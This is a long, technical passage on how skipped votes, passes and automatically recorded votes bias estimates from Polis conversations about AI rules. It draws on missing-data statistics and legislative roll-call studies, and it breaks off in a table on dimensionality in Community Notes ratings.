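A skipped vote counts as 0 in the vote table, halfway between agree and disagree. That is reasonable if the person is torn, but wrong if they are hiding a firm opinion.

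*Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of notes from an experienced organiser, defends passing as a legitimate choice when a statement mixes good and bad ideas, rests on a premise the voter rejects or is worded too strongly. It advises people who pass to then write a version they can fully agree or disagree with. In the AI exercise, someone who objected to the wording of an early rule had to reach the 30-vote minimum before submitting their own version.

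The Polis developers kept the pass button vague on purpose. In *An icon for "pass"?*, a public discussion of Polis's design, they argue that a catch-all option makes the meaning of "agree" and "disagree" clearer. One contributor suggests offering several buttons that would all count as zero. If Polis also stored which button people pressed, analysts could separate the reasons without changing the map. A Dutch team reports in the same discussion that its test users were unsure about the third option and weren't inclined to use it, so the number of passes may depend partly on the label. The AI exercise labeled the button "Pass / Unsure", which mentions only one of the possible reasons.

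Polis treats passes inconsistently. It counts a pass as a neutral opinion on the map but counts it against the statement in the priority formula. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty*, reports list any statement on which more than 30% of the people who saw it passed, as a possible opening for education and dialogue. In the plot of a full vote table in the project's *Sparse Matrix*, yellow marks both passes and statements the person did not see.

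Some people pass much more than others. The median participant in Gelauff's collection passed on 9.5% of votes. At least a quarter never passed, partly because many people cast only a few votes, and a tenth passed on 47% or more. The rate in the AI exercise was probably similar. Huang and colleagues also multiplied the polarization index by the share of votes that were not passes, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.23. This suggests that people passed on a typical statement about 8% of the time, though the estimate is loose because of rounding.

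At that rate, an average participant passed on about three statements and had no recorded vote on 237. Passes are therefore about 1% of the skipped votes, but they are the most likely to depend on what the person thought of the rule.

People pass on some statements because of the statement itself. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that moderators eventually rejected with others in the same conversation that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements received 6.7 percentage points more passes (95% interval 3.8 to 9.8) and 9.3 points less agreement, but not clearly more disagreement. Moderators are supposed to remove nonsense, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea, so people probably passed on many of these statements because they were poor. But moderators might also have rejected some statements because people kept passing on them. The AI exercise was heavily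 moderated, so poor wording probably accounts for fewer of the passes on its final list.

### Votes that nobody cast

The vote table also contains some votes that participants did not cast themselves. When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records an agree vote for them, on the assumption that they support it.

Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting each author's opinion of their own statement from their earlier votes and from how other people voted on the same pairs of statements. An author gets a negative score if people who agreed with the statements the author had supported tended to disagree with the author's new one. Of the 14,105 statements that participants had written, 6,980 had enough overlapping votes for a score. The score was negative for 1,289 of these (18.5%), meaning that Polis recorded an agreement where the author's other votes pointed to disagreement.

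Some of these authors may have wanted to see how others would react to an idea they themselves disagreed with. But the method is imprecise, so a negative score doesn't prove that the author disagreed. As a check, Gelauff compared 3,725 of these statements with the next statement the same author voted on. Predicted support was higher for the author's own statement, but only by 0.078 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.107). A more precise method would probably find a larger gap and fewer disagreements.

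In the AI exercise, automatic agreement can hardly affect an axis, because the final list could include at most 275 such votes, out of 38,252 in total. It matters more for a statement with very few votes. If only one other person votes, and disagrees, the statement appears to split people evenly even though the only vote actually cast was against it.

Polis attributes seed statements to the organiser, who then appears to agree with all of them. In the AI exercise, the organiser would appear to want both the common good placed above individual rights and individual liberty above collective welfare. Anyone analysing the published votes should check for a row of votes like this and remove it.

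### Abstention in legislatures

Legislative records have gaps too, and they don't always show the reason. In *Two-Way Latent Grouping Model for User Preference Prediction*, Savia, Puolamäki and colleagues (2005) analysed 514,983 votes that 679 members of the British parliament cast on 1,272 issues in 1997. About 40% of the possible votes are missing, far more than in the US House. Savia and colleagues explain that a member may have been absent or may have had tactical reasons not to take a stand. A member who cares little about the outcome also has less reason to turn up, and all three reasons would look the same in the data.

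In a roll-call model, a member who skips a vote out of indifference may be close to the cut point, where yes and no are equally likely, while one who stays away to avoid openly defying their party may be far from it and would have voted against their colleagues. We can't infer anything about a member's position from an absence due to illness.

Polis data have an advantage over parliamentary voting records because they distinguish a pass from a statement the participant never voted on. Polis participants can't choose which statement comes next, but members of parliament usually know what they will vote on and can decide to stay away. A missing vote in parliament is often closer to a pass than to an unseen statement. Tactical passes are probably rarer on Polis because participants have no party leaders to offend.

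### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by whether the reason a value is missing is related to the value itself. In *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model*, Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet (2020) give a simple model of each kind and use these models to study non-voters in the lower house of the French parliament.

Votes are missing completely at random if the chance that a vote is missing doesn't depend on any vote, recorded or missing. They are missing at random if that chance depends on recorded data but not on the missing opinion once that data is accounted for. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing opinion.

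In the models below, F is the logistic curve from the ideal point model:

| Kind | Chance that a vote is recorded | Example with an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | F(μ) | A fair draw decides which 40 rules each person sees, and Ana's draw does not include the rule against racist remarks. |
| Missing at random | F(μ + A + C) | Early participants reject "The AI should be obedient to the user", so Polis rarely shows it to later ones. |
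| Missing not at random | F(μ + A + C + B + D) for someone who would agree, F(μ + A + C − B − D) for someone who would disagree | People who oppose "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" pass to avoid saying so. |

Here μ sets the overall rate, A reflects how readily the person votes, and C reflects how often people vote on the statement (these letters are not the counts in the priority formula). B and D measure how much the person's opinion affects whether they vote. If μ + A + C is 0 and B + D is 1, someone who would agree has a 73% chance of voting, compared with 27% for someone who would disagree. The recorded votes then make the statement look more popular than it is.

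Frisch and colleagues note that online ratings are often missing not at random, because some people rate mostly when they are satisfied and others when they are dissatisfied. Polis avoids part of this problem by choosing which statements to show people. It bases its choice on recorded votes, so votes that are missing because a statement wasn't shown are missing at random. An analyst who deletes the passes, or the votes on rejected statements, loses some of the information that explains why those votes are missing.

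The gaps people leave when they quit are harder to classify. Someone who is bored or has reached 40 votes may leave for reasons unrelated to the next rule. Someone who leaves after rejecting five rules in a row has recorded those five votes, so an analyst can take them into account. But if someone leaves because of the rule on the screen, the gap depends on an opinion that Polis never recorded.

People's opinions may also affect how many statements they vote on. Gelauff found that, among statements of similar length and controversy, participants took 10.1% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority. This held in 153 of 155 conversations. A vote usually takes about seven seconds, so the delay is less than a second. People with unusual opinions might therefore cast slightly fewer votes in the same time, but the effect is too small to explain many of the missing votes.

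The votes alone can't show whether passes are missing at random, since that would require knowing what the people who passed thought. Organisers could find out by asking a random sample of them why they passed and how they would have voted if forced to choose.

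## How skipped votes bias the estimates

Suppose 100 people see a rule and 60 of them support it. If every supporter votes but half of the 40 opponents skip, the recorded votes are 60 agrees and 20 disagrees, or 75% in favour. With 10,000 participants who behave the same way, the margin of error would be smaller, but the recorded figure would still be 75% instead of 60%.

The error is easiest to see in odds:

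recorded odds of agreeing = true odds × (chance that a supporter votes ÷ chance that an opponent votes)

If 60% of people support a rule and supporters are twice as likely to vote as opponents, the true odds of support are 1.5, but the recorded odds are 3, so support appears to be 75%. On the logarithmic scale inside the S-shaped curve, this selective skipping adds ln 2, or about 0.69. A larger gap in voting rates biases the estimate more. If supporters have a 73% chance of voting and opponents a 27% chance, a rule with 60% support appears to have 80%. It would then rank above a rule with 70% support whose opponents all voted.

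The effect on a consensus score depends on whether the silent opponents press "pass" or close the page. Group-aware consensus counts passes as votes, so if the 20 silent opponents pass, the software divides 60 agrees by 100 votes and gets 60%, the right answer. If they close the page, it divides by 80 and gets 75%. Counting passes understates support when supporters are the ones who pass. With 20 silent supporters and no silent opponents, the same calculation gives 40%.

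Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021) show the distortion in *Causal Matrix Completion*, using simulated ratings from 1 to 5. They took one set of ratings and hid some of them in several ways. When each rating had the same 35% chance of being hidden, the remaining ratings had the same distribution as the full set. When ratings were missing not at random, the distribution of the remaining ratings clearly differed from that of the full set.

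### Why people who vote little look moderate

Polis fills in each missing vote with the statement's average, which counts as zero when it calculates a participant's position. Before any correction, someone who voted on 38 of the 275 statements in the AI exercise would therefore be only 14% (38/275) as far from the centre as if she had voted on all of them. This assumes that her opinions on the remaining statements are equally strong and that the statements she saw have typical weights.

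Polis then multiplies her position by √(275/38), or 2.7, which brings it to 37% of its full distance from the center. In general, the correction leaves people at √(Cₚ/C) of their full distance, where Cₚ is the number of statements they voted on and C is the total. If two people have the same opinions but one casts four times as many votes, that person ends up twice as far from the center.

The table compares this with an ideal point model fitted only to recorded votes. Its last column is based on the same favourable assumptions about the prior and the statements as the earlier margin-of-error calculation.

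| Votes cast, out of 275 | Polis, before correction | Polis, after correction | Ideal point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 16% | 64% |
| 20 | 7% | 27% | 83% |
| 38 | 14% | 37% | 90% |
| 100 | 36% | 60% | 96% |
| 275 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The square root is the right correction for people whose votes have nothing to do with the axis. Their random pushes partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of votes, and the correction gives all such voters the same spread. The correction is too weak for people with a consistent opinion, because their pushes add up in proportion to the number of votes. Multiplying by the full ratio, 275/38, would fix that but would place people with a few random votes far out on the map, so no single multiplier works for both groups.

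The true figure for the AI exercise could be higher than 37%, because Polis tends to show statements with large weights early, which offsets some of the pull towards the centre. But if the bug that counted moderated statements as votes was still there in 2023, the average participant reached only about 15% of the full distance.

The pull can also put people in the wrong opinion group. Suppose most participants voted on everything and form two groups, a large one centred at −0.5 and a small one centred at 2. The boundary lies midway between them, at 0.75. Someone who shares the small group's opinions but cast only 38 votes would be placed at about 0.74 and assigned to the large group.

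Leaving out the empty cells removes most of this pull. The rest comes from the prior and is stronger when the votes are uninformative. If every rule had 95% support, 38 votes would bring a person only 64% of the way. However, a Bayesian model gives a margin of error, so an analyst can tell a moderate from someone who has hardly voted. In simulations for a study of the Colombian Senate, *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021), the estimates became more uncertain, as they should, when more votes were missing.

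Selective skipping can still move a person's estimated position. Suppose Dev's position is 1 and he votes on two sets of rules of equal size, a left-leaning set with a discrimination of −1 and a right-leaning set with a discrimination of 1, all with an α of zero. He would agree with 27% of the left-leaning rules and 73% of the right-leaning ones. If he skips half of the left-leaning rules he opposes, his recorded agreement with that set rises to 42%, and his estimated position from both sets falls to about 0.65.

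If the voter instead skips half of all the rules he opposes, his recorded agreement rises to 42% on one set and 84% on the other. A model with an intercept for each voter can attribute this increase to a general readiness to agree and still place him at 1. A general reluctance to disagree therefore biases estimated positions less than a reluctance to disagree about one sensitive topic.

### How an axis can shrink or turn

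Suppose a hypothetical survey has two camps of 500 people each. In the first, 80% agree that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and 20% agree that it should protect free speech. In the second, the percentages are reversed. Within each camp, the two votes are unrelated. If everyone votes on both rules, the correlation between the votes is −0.36.

Now suppose that three quarters of the people in the second camp who oppose the rule on marginalised communities skip it. The correlation among people who voted on both rules shrinks to −0.17. If everyone in the second camp skipped that rule, the correlation would be zero, because all the remaining votes would come from one camp.

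Skipped votes also change the direction of the axis. We can see this by adding the rule on individual liberty, with the same support in each camp as the rule on free speech. With complete votes, a principal component analysis of the three correlations gives each rule a weight of 0.58, ignoring the signs. With the skipped votes, the weight of the rule on marginalised communities falls to 0.45 and the other two rise to 0.63. The topic that people avoided therefore contributes less to the axis, although nobody has changed their mind.

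An ideal point model fitted only to the recorded votes has the same problem. In the second camp, skipped votes raise recorded support for the rule on marginalised communities from 20% to 50%, which moves the log odds from −1.39 to 0. In the first camp, the log odds stay at 1.39. This halves the gap in log odds between the camps, and with it the estimated discrimination.

If opponents in both camps had skipped at the same rate, both log odds would have risen by 1.39 and the gap would have stayed the same. The model would still overstate the rule's support, but it would recover the axis correctly, because selective skipping distorts the axis only when opponents in one camp skip more often than those in the other.

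Passes can also create an axis of their own. Polis codes an agree as 1, a pass as 0 and a disagree as −1, so a pass is neutral only if the average vote is 0. In the AI exercise, the share agreeing with a typical statement exceeded the share disagreeing by about 0.75, so the average vote was about 0.75. A pass is 0.75 below that average and a disagree is 1.75 below it, so a pass on a popular rule moves someone in the same direction as a disagree, and about 43% as far.

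If enough people pass often, an axis may separate people who agree from people who would rather not answer. Analysts can check for this by comparing participants' positions on the axis with how often they passed.

### Weighting the recorded votes

One remedy is to give more weight to votes that were unlikely to be recorded. Suppose Polis rarely shows a rule that 80% of light voters and 50% of heavy voters support. If each of 900 light voters has a 10% chance of voting on it and each of 100 heavy voters has a 55% chance, the table would hold about 90 votes from light voters and 55 from heavy ones, and 69% of them would be in favour. Dividing each vote by its chance of being recorded, so that a light voter's vote counts 10 times and a heavy voter's 1.8 times, gives the true figure of 77%.

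This works only if the chances depend on things the analyst knows. In the opening example, an analyst who knows only that 80 of 100 people voted would count every vote 1.25 times and get 75% again. The right weights would be 1 for supporters and 2 for opponents, but finding them requires knowing what the people who didn't vote thought. Political surveys commonly weight respondents to match the population, and *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) likewise warns that these weights can fail when respondents and nonrespondents differ on the opinion being measured.

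Weighting also requires every vote to have some chance of being recorded. In a Polis conversation, people who left before a statement was written had no chance of voting on it, so weighting can't correct for their missing votes. According to Agarwal and colleagues, most work on tables with selective gaps assumes that every entry has a nonzero chance of being recorded and that gaps occur independently of one another. In their experiments, methods that used weighting did about as well as the same methods without it.

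Their alternative looks for a block of recorded votes around each gap. To predict Ana's vote on the liberty rule, it would find people who voted on that rule and on several rules that Ana voted on, and combine their votes so that the result matches hers on the rules they share. The method allows chances of zero, and it recovered the distribution of ratings in all the simulations described above. But it assumes that the gaps depend only on people's underlying leanings, and not on anything else that affects a particular vote. It also needs a lot of overlap, so large enough blocks would be hard to find in the AI exercise.

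### Modelling the skip together with the vote

A joint model treats a skip as a third possible outcome. If p is the true chance of agreeing, r₁ the chance that a supporter votes and r₀ the chance that an opponent votes, then:

P(recorded agree) = p·r₁

P(recorded disagree) = (1 − p)·r₀

P(skip) = 1 − p·r₁ − (1 − p)·r₀

For a single rule, these equations have too many unknowns. All three explanations below produce exactly 60 agrees, 20 disagrees and 20 skips from 100 people:

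| True support | Supporters who vote | Opponents who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 100% |

A joint model of votes and skips must get the missing information from assumptions, such as how a voter's position affects the chance of skipping. If those assumptions are wrong, its estimates can be further off than those from a model that ignores the skips.

Analysts can treat a pass as a separate answer instead of guessing how the person would have voted. The simplest way is to divide votes into "agree" and "anything else". *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) does this with votes from South Korea's National Assembly. It counts both abstentions and votes against a bill as a lack of support, but treats absences as missing. This coding is more suitable for a legislature, where abstaining can be a mild form of opposition,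 than for a website where people may pass because they don't understand a rule.

A more flexible model gives "pass" its own intercept and discrimination, so an analyst can test whether people on one side pass more often. It doesn't show whether people who pass secretly oppose the rule.

Political scientists have built models that estimate voting and abstention together for legislatures where abstention is common. Rosas and Shomer, in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics*, point out that both NOMINATE and the Bayesian ideal point model assume that the reasons for abstaining can be ignored. They extended the Bayesian model to include abstention and applied it to two assemblies. One was the Argentine Congress of 1993–1995, where 32% of votes were abstentions or unrecorded, according to *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022), a review of roll-call methods. The extended model identified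 the bills with the most abstention, but according to the review there were too few roll calls to generalise from.

Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News Is News*, developed the approach for legislators with "competing principals", or more than one boss. A member whose party leaders and local backers want different votes can avoid offending either by staying away. Modelling this changed the conclusions considerably in both simulated and real data. However, Rosas and colleagues warn that measures of fit can't show whether the joint model is better than one that ignores skipped votes, so the choice has to rest on a theory of why people abstain. The three explanations in the table, for example, fit the same votes equally well.

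#### The French National Assembly

Frisch and colleagues applied a joint model to 1,256 ballots held in 2018 by the 577 members of the French National Assembly. In about 85% of the member-ballot pairs, the member voted neither yes nor no. Most members were absent for most of the ballots, which covered amendments and procedural motions. Frisch and colleagues merged abstentions with absences because abstentions were rare.

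The analysis used a latent block model, which sorts members into classes and ballots into classes at the same time. Each combination of member class and ballot class has a single probability of a yes vote. The analysis also included the model of votes missing not at random described in the previous section.

Frisch and colleagues simulated tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, three classes of each, and about 35% of the cells missing. As the gaps became more selective, a block model that treated them as missing at random did worse, until its classes were close to random. The joint model's error stayed near the lowest achievable level, about 12%. But the test favoured the joint model, because the researchers had used that same model to generate the gaps.

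On the French votes, the joint model scored better than the best model that treated skipped votes as missing at random, using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. The joint model had 14 classes of members and 14 of ballots, while the other needed 19 and 23. The member classes largely matched the parties. Opposition members were more likely to turn up when they supported a text, probably because they were outnumbered and needed every vote for their own amendments. The government's supporters were more likely to turn up when they opposed a text. The joint model also predicts that most absent members would have voted against most of the opposition's texts.

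This picture of parliament is plausible, but the study couldn't compare the predicted votes with real ones. It relied instead on the fit criterion, to which Rosas and colleagues' warning applies, and on the match with party labels. That match shows that the model found a real pattern in attendance, but it is weaker evidence that the model predicted the absent members' opinions correctly.

An analyst who uses the same joint model on a Polis table should apply it only to statements that people saw. French members decide when to turn up, whereas most gaps in the AI exercise exist because Polis never showed the statement. If the model were fitted to all the empty cells, its estimates of people's opinions could reflect which statements the software showed them.

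#### The US Senate

*Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (Yuanhong A, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the chance of recording a vote is the product of two parts. One part can be any number for each cell, and the other is a function of the vote alone, and is the same for everyone. Neither part has to be estimated, because the method compares pairs of recorded votes in the same row or column, and both parts cancel out of the comparison.

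For yes-or-no votes, this assumption means that the ratio of supporters' to opponents' probability of voting is the same in every cell. Selective skipping then shifts all the log odds by the same constant. A and colleagues prove that this constant can't be estimated from the votes, so their method can recover the order of the cells but not the overall level of support. The assumption also excludes the case that distorts an axis, in which one camp avoids one topic.

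They tested the method on 159,186 US Senate votes by 139 senators on 1,648 bills from 2009 to 2014. In each of 50 runs, they hid a random 20% of the recorded votes and fitted seven methods to the rest. Each method's score is the average rank it gave to the hidden votes that followed the Republican position. A rank of 0% is the top of the predicted ranking, so lower scores are better, and random guessing gives 50%.

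| What the method ranks | New method | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Bills, for each senator | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| Senators, for each bill | 19.7% | 21.1% |
| All cells together | 16.9% | 17.9% |

The gains are consistent but small. On film ratings, where people choose what to watch and rate, the gain for all cells together was larger, a drop from 31.1% to 26.7%. This fits the idea that the method helps more when people select their own items, though the two tables also differ in other ways.

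The Senate is also a poor place to study selective skipping. The average senator misses only 5–10% of roll calls, according to *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025). The table has 69,886 empty cells. Since the Senate has 100 seats, at least 64,272 of those cells (92%) belong to people who weren't in office at the time and so couldn't have skipped the vote.

The test has a more basic limit, as does any held-out test on recorded votes. It hid only votes that senators had chosen to cast, so a method can predict those well and still be wrong about the votes they skipped. Some of the gain may also come from the method's logistic-type loss, which suits yes-or-no votes, rather than from its treatment of gaps. Only the simulations could check the estimates for missing cells, and there the new method had a large advantage. In yes-or-no tables with 400 rows and columns, its typical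 error was 0.71, against 0.97 or more for the others. Guessing zero everywhere would have given an error of about 1.

### Worst-case bounds

Analysts can also report every level of support that the recorded votes allow. If a share q of people answered and a share s of them agreed, true support must lie between:

lowest = q·s (everyone who skipped would disagree)

highest = q·s + (1 − q) (everyone who skipped would agree)

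The distance between the two is 1 − q, the share who skipped. For a rule with 80% approval among the answers, the range depends heavily on how many people answered:

| Share who answered | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (at most the average in the AI exercise) | 11% | 97% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. They criticise pollsters for reporting a single figure that assumes answers are missing at random. They are nearly as doubtful about joint models of response and opinion, whose assumptions are also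 hard to defend. They also reject the common belief that adding more background information about people generally makes the missing-at-random assumption safer.

Between the two extremes, an analyst can assume that people who skipped differ from those who answered by at most a set amount. If support among the skippers is within 10 percentage points of the 80% among those who answered, the first range in the table narrows to 71–89%. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. The 10-point limit is hard to defend, and they suggest following up with people who didn't respond to learn how different they tend to be.

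For Polis data, the worst case is too pessimistic about most of the missing votes. It allows that everyone who never saw a rule might oppose it, but the software chose which rules people saw, mostly without regard to their opinions. An analyst could reasonably assume that people who never saw a rule resemble those who did, and apply the worst case only to passes. If 8% of the people who saw a rule passed and 80% of the rest agreed, support lies between 74% and 82%.

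This range leaves out people who closed the page while a statement was on the screen. They can't account for many gaps, because a participant can leave only once per visit. If each of the 1,002 participants visited once, that is about four departures for each of the 275 statements, compared with an average of 139 votes. However, these departures could be concentrated on a few offensive or confusing statements, and people who leave in annoyance also miss the statements they would have seen later.

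### Choosing representative statements from incomplete votes

Some uses of the votes need neither an axis nor accurate approval rates. For example, an organiser may only want a short list of statements in which every sizeable group finds something to agree with. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) study how many votes this requires. Their minimum standard, justified representation, applies to any group that is large enough to deserve one place on the list and whose members all agree with the same statement. For a list of five, a group is large enough if it includes at least a fifth of the participants. The standard requires at least one member of each such group to agree with something on the list.

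Approval rates alone aren't enough to meet this standard. Suppose the organiser wants to choose two of three statements. Half of the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but if the organiser chooses 2 and 3, half the participants agree with nothing on the list. To distinguish this list from one that includes statement 1, the organiser needs people who voted on at least two of the three statements.

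For longer lists, the organiser may need people who voted on the same larger sets of statements, and the number of such sets grows very fast. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of voters needed grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the number of statements, for any method that decides in advance which statements people will see. Doubling the number of statements would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. The proof considers the worst possible pattern of opinions, so real conversations may need far fewer voters.

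The number of voters needed falls sharply if the software can use earlier votes to choose which statements to show. Halpern and colleagues' adaptive method starts with any list of statements and shows it to new voters along with other statements. It replaces a statement on the list with one of the others when the change would represent more people whom the list represents poorly. With this method, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it still rises steeply with the length of the list.

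Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of 5, 7 and 10 statements and 20 votes per person. They removed statements with over 60% approval to make the task harder. The improved version met a stricter standard of representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the statements with the most support failed in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

The tests needed complete votes, so Halpern and colleagues first filled in the missing votes with a low-rank model. The simulated voters may therefore have had more orderly opinions than real ones. Both the proofs and the tests also assume that people vote on every statement they see. If members of a minority skip the statements that set them apart, the method can't detect that they need a place on the list.

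### Collecting votes with fewer harmful gaps

Organisers can prevent some of these problems by assigning statements at random. If each of 1,002 participants had voted on a random 40 of the 275 statements, every statement would have about 146 votes. For a rule with 80% support, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points, and the worst-case range of 11–97% would no longer apply, because votes would be missing only by chance. But only about 21 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. Cutting the list to 80 statements would raise that to about 247, which would make an axis much easier to estimate.

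Random assignment works best with a fixed list, but Polis participants add statements as they go. An organiser could collect statements first, close the list and then invite people to vote. Halpern and colleagues mention that Polis organisers have set such deadlines. They also suggest combining two methods of choosing what people see, so an organiser could select some statements at random and the rest by priority. The random part would give unbiased estimates, except for any bias from passes and early exits, while the rest would still steer participants towards statements that people find useful.

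The software should also log every statement it shows, with the time and the statement's probability of being chosen. The log for the AI exercise would have had about 39,000 rows, one for each vote and each exit. Analysts could then weight votes using the true probabilities instead of estimates, and distinguish people who left while viewing a statement from people who never saw it.

Neither measure shows what people who passed were thinking, so the organiser would still need to follow up with a random sample of them. If 8% of people passed on a statement, the worst-case range is 8 points wide. If the organiser contacted all of them and half answered, the range would shrink to 4 points. Sampling 300 passes from the whole exercise would cost less and would show whether passing usually hides opposition, but the sample would include only about one pass per statement, too few to correct the figure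 for any single rule.

Election researchers have used follow-ups in a similar way. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses records of repeated attempts to contact people for a follow-up to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, after the 2020 election. Its method assumes, roughly, that the link between voting and willingness to respond stays the same from one attempt to the next. It found strong evidence that people who voted were more likely to respond, and its corrected estimates came close to the official turnout. An organiser who made the same correction to estimates of opinion on AI rules would have no official count to check them against.

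## How many dimensions the votes support

Polis always draws two axes, and a roll-call or low-rank model fits as many as the analyst requests. To find out how many the votes support, the analyst has to compare models with different numbers of axes. The comparison is easy to misread because votes can look disorderly either when people disagree along several dimensions or when they disagree along one dimension that only loosely determines their votes (low constraint).

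### Dimensions and constraint

Two invented populations vote on rules that half of the people support. In the loose population, people are either cautious or permissive about AI, and every rule is about that difference. People often vote against their general view, so a cautious person accepts a cautious rule only 62% of the time (a discrimination of 0.5, with people at −1 and 1).

In the strict population, half of the rules are about medical advice and half are about free speech. Each person holds one of two views on each subject, and all four combinations are equally common. People vote according to their view 98% of the time (a discrimination of 4). The table shows how many votes a model would predict correctly if it were given everyone's position.

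| Population | No axis | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, one dimension | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Strict, two dimensions | 50% | 74% | 98% |

One axis predicts more votes in the strict population than in the loose one, even though only the loose population is one-dimensional. In the loose population, any two votes have a correlation of just 0.06, but a second axis would not predict any more votes, so the low correlation does not mean there are many hidden dimensions.

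Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, argue that political scientists often confuse the two ideas. They define both within the standard ideal point model, P(yes) = F(βx − α), extended to D dimensions. D is the number of positions per person that the model needs. Constraint is how much better the model predicts votes when it knows those positions. Without them, it must give everyone the same probability. If F is the normal curve and positions follow a standard bell curve, that probability is:

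P(yes) = F(−α / √(1 + β₁² + … + β_D²))

In a model with one dimension, α = −0.5 and β = 1, everyone's predicted chance of saying yes is 64% when their positions are unknown. When the positions are known, it is 93% for someone at 1 and 31% for someone at −1. If β were close to zero, knowing the positions would hardly change the prediction.

To measure both quantities, Marble and Tyler used a held-out test. They hid a random 10% of the answers, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They couldn't hide all of a person's answers, or all the answers to a question, because the model needs some of them to estimate that person's position or that question's parameters. In most of their analyses they did this ten times, so that each answer was hidden once. The best number of dimensions is the one that predicts hidden answers best. Fit to the visible answers is a poor guide, because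 each extra dimension lets the model fit more of the noise in them.

| Data | People | Votes or questions | Correct with one axis | Gain over no axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate votes, 2005–2007 | 102 | 645 | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
| Survey of state legislators | 225 | 31 | 83% | over 20 points |
| Questionnaire for candidates | 12,794 | 225 | 75% | under 10 points |
| American National Election Studies, 2012 | 2,054 | 28 | 69% | 7 points |
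| Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, 2012 | 54,068 | 10 | 71% | 8 points |

Marble and Tyler conclude that one dimension best describes both politicians and the public. On the 2012 election study, adding dimensions beyond the first made predictions of hidden answers worse. A second dimension improved predictions on the candidates' questionnaire by about 2 points, but the questionnaire's wording varied across states and years, and 79% of the possible answers were missing.

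Politicians' answers showed more constraint than the public's. One axis predicted about two thirds of politicians' otherwise unpredictable answers, compared with about a fifth of the public's. The gap remained when both groups answered the same questions. On a set of bills that the Senate had voted on, one axis predicted nearly 90% of senators' votes, 71% of the public's answers, and 79% of answers from members of the public who were demographically similar to senators.

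Marble and Tyler point out that similar models of Netflix film ratings can use 30 or 60 dimensions before overfitting worsens their predictions, so the result isn't simply a limit of the method. However, their no-axis model has an intercept for each question but none for each person, so differences in how readily people agree could account for some of the first axis's gain. A test on Polis votes should include an intercept for each voter from the start.

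### Evidence for more than one axis in public opinion

Other researchers find more than one dimension. *Ideological Heterogeneity and the Rise of Donald Trump* argues that American political elites compete along one dimension while the public's attitudes follow two, one economic and one social. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2021) propose an "anti-establishment" dimension orthogonal to the left-right dimension, which they link to belief in conspiracy theories and aggression towards other groups.

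*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) uses a survey that asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in January and late February 2014. It divides the variation in answers to each question into three parts: ideology, which a person's answers on other issues can predict; idiosyncrasy, which those answers can't predict but which is the same both times; and instability, which changes. With ideology measured on one dimension, it explained 14% of the variation, averaged over the questions, while idiosyncrasy explained 42% and instability 45%. Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share to 24%.

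This seems to contradict Marble and Tyler, who used the first round of the same survey in one of their comparisons. But the 24% is a share of the variation in the answers used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how well a second dimension would predict hidden answers.

A real second dimension can also add little to predictions if it is strongly correlated with the first. In the survey analysis described earlier, positions on health policy and on other issues had a correlation of 0.65. The main axis through two such sets of positions would account for 82.5% of their variance, leaving 17.5% for the second. A gain that small is easy to miss when constraint is low.

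The questions asked also affect how many dimensions a study finds. Marble and Tyler's data on the public were mostly about government policy, which may have given an anti-establishment dimension little chance to appear.

People probably answer questions about AI rules less consistently than they answered these policy questions. Lauderdale and colleagues expect instability to rise, and the other two parts to shrink, on less prominent issues. A Polis participant votes on each statement only once, so the votes don't show whether an unusual answer is a firm opinion or one that would have been different a month later.

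### Why shares of variance mislead

Analysts often judge a factor's importance by its share of the variance. In Andreou and Sirivianos's two-factor model of Community Notes, the first factor accounted for 57.4% of the variance in the notes' positions and the second for 42.6%, so by this measure the second looks almost as important as the first.

To check this, they shuffled the rating values but kept the same raters matched to the same notes, so the ratings no longer had any connection with viewpoint. The two factors then split the variance 50/50, because noise has no main direction and each factor picks up about as much of it as the other. A large share of variance is therefore not evidence that an axis is real.

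A held-out test does distinguish the two cases. On the scrambled data, two factors predicted hidden ratings slightly worse than intercepts alone, by 0.0002. On real data, Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings and measured the typical error of the predictions, on a scale where "not helpful" is 0, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "helpful" is 1:

| Factors | Error, July 2026 data (55.7 million ratings) | Improvement | Error, June 2026 data (212.9 million ratings) |
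|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – | 0.3759 |
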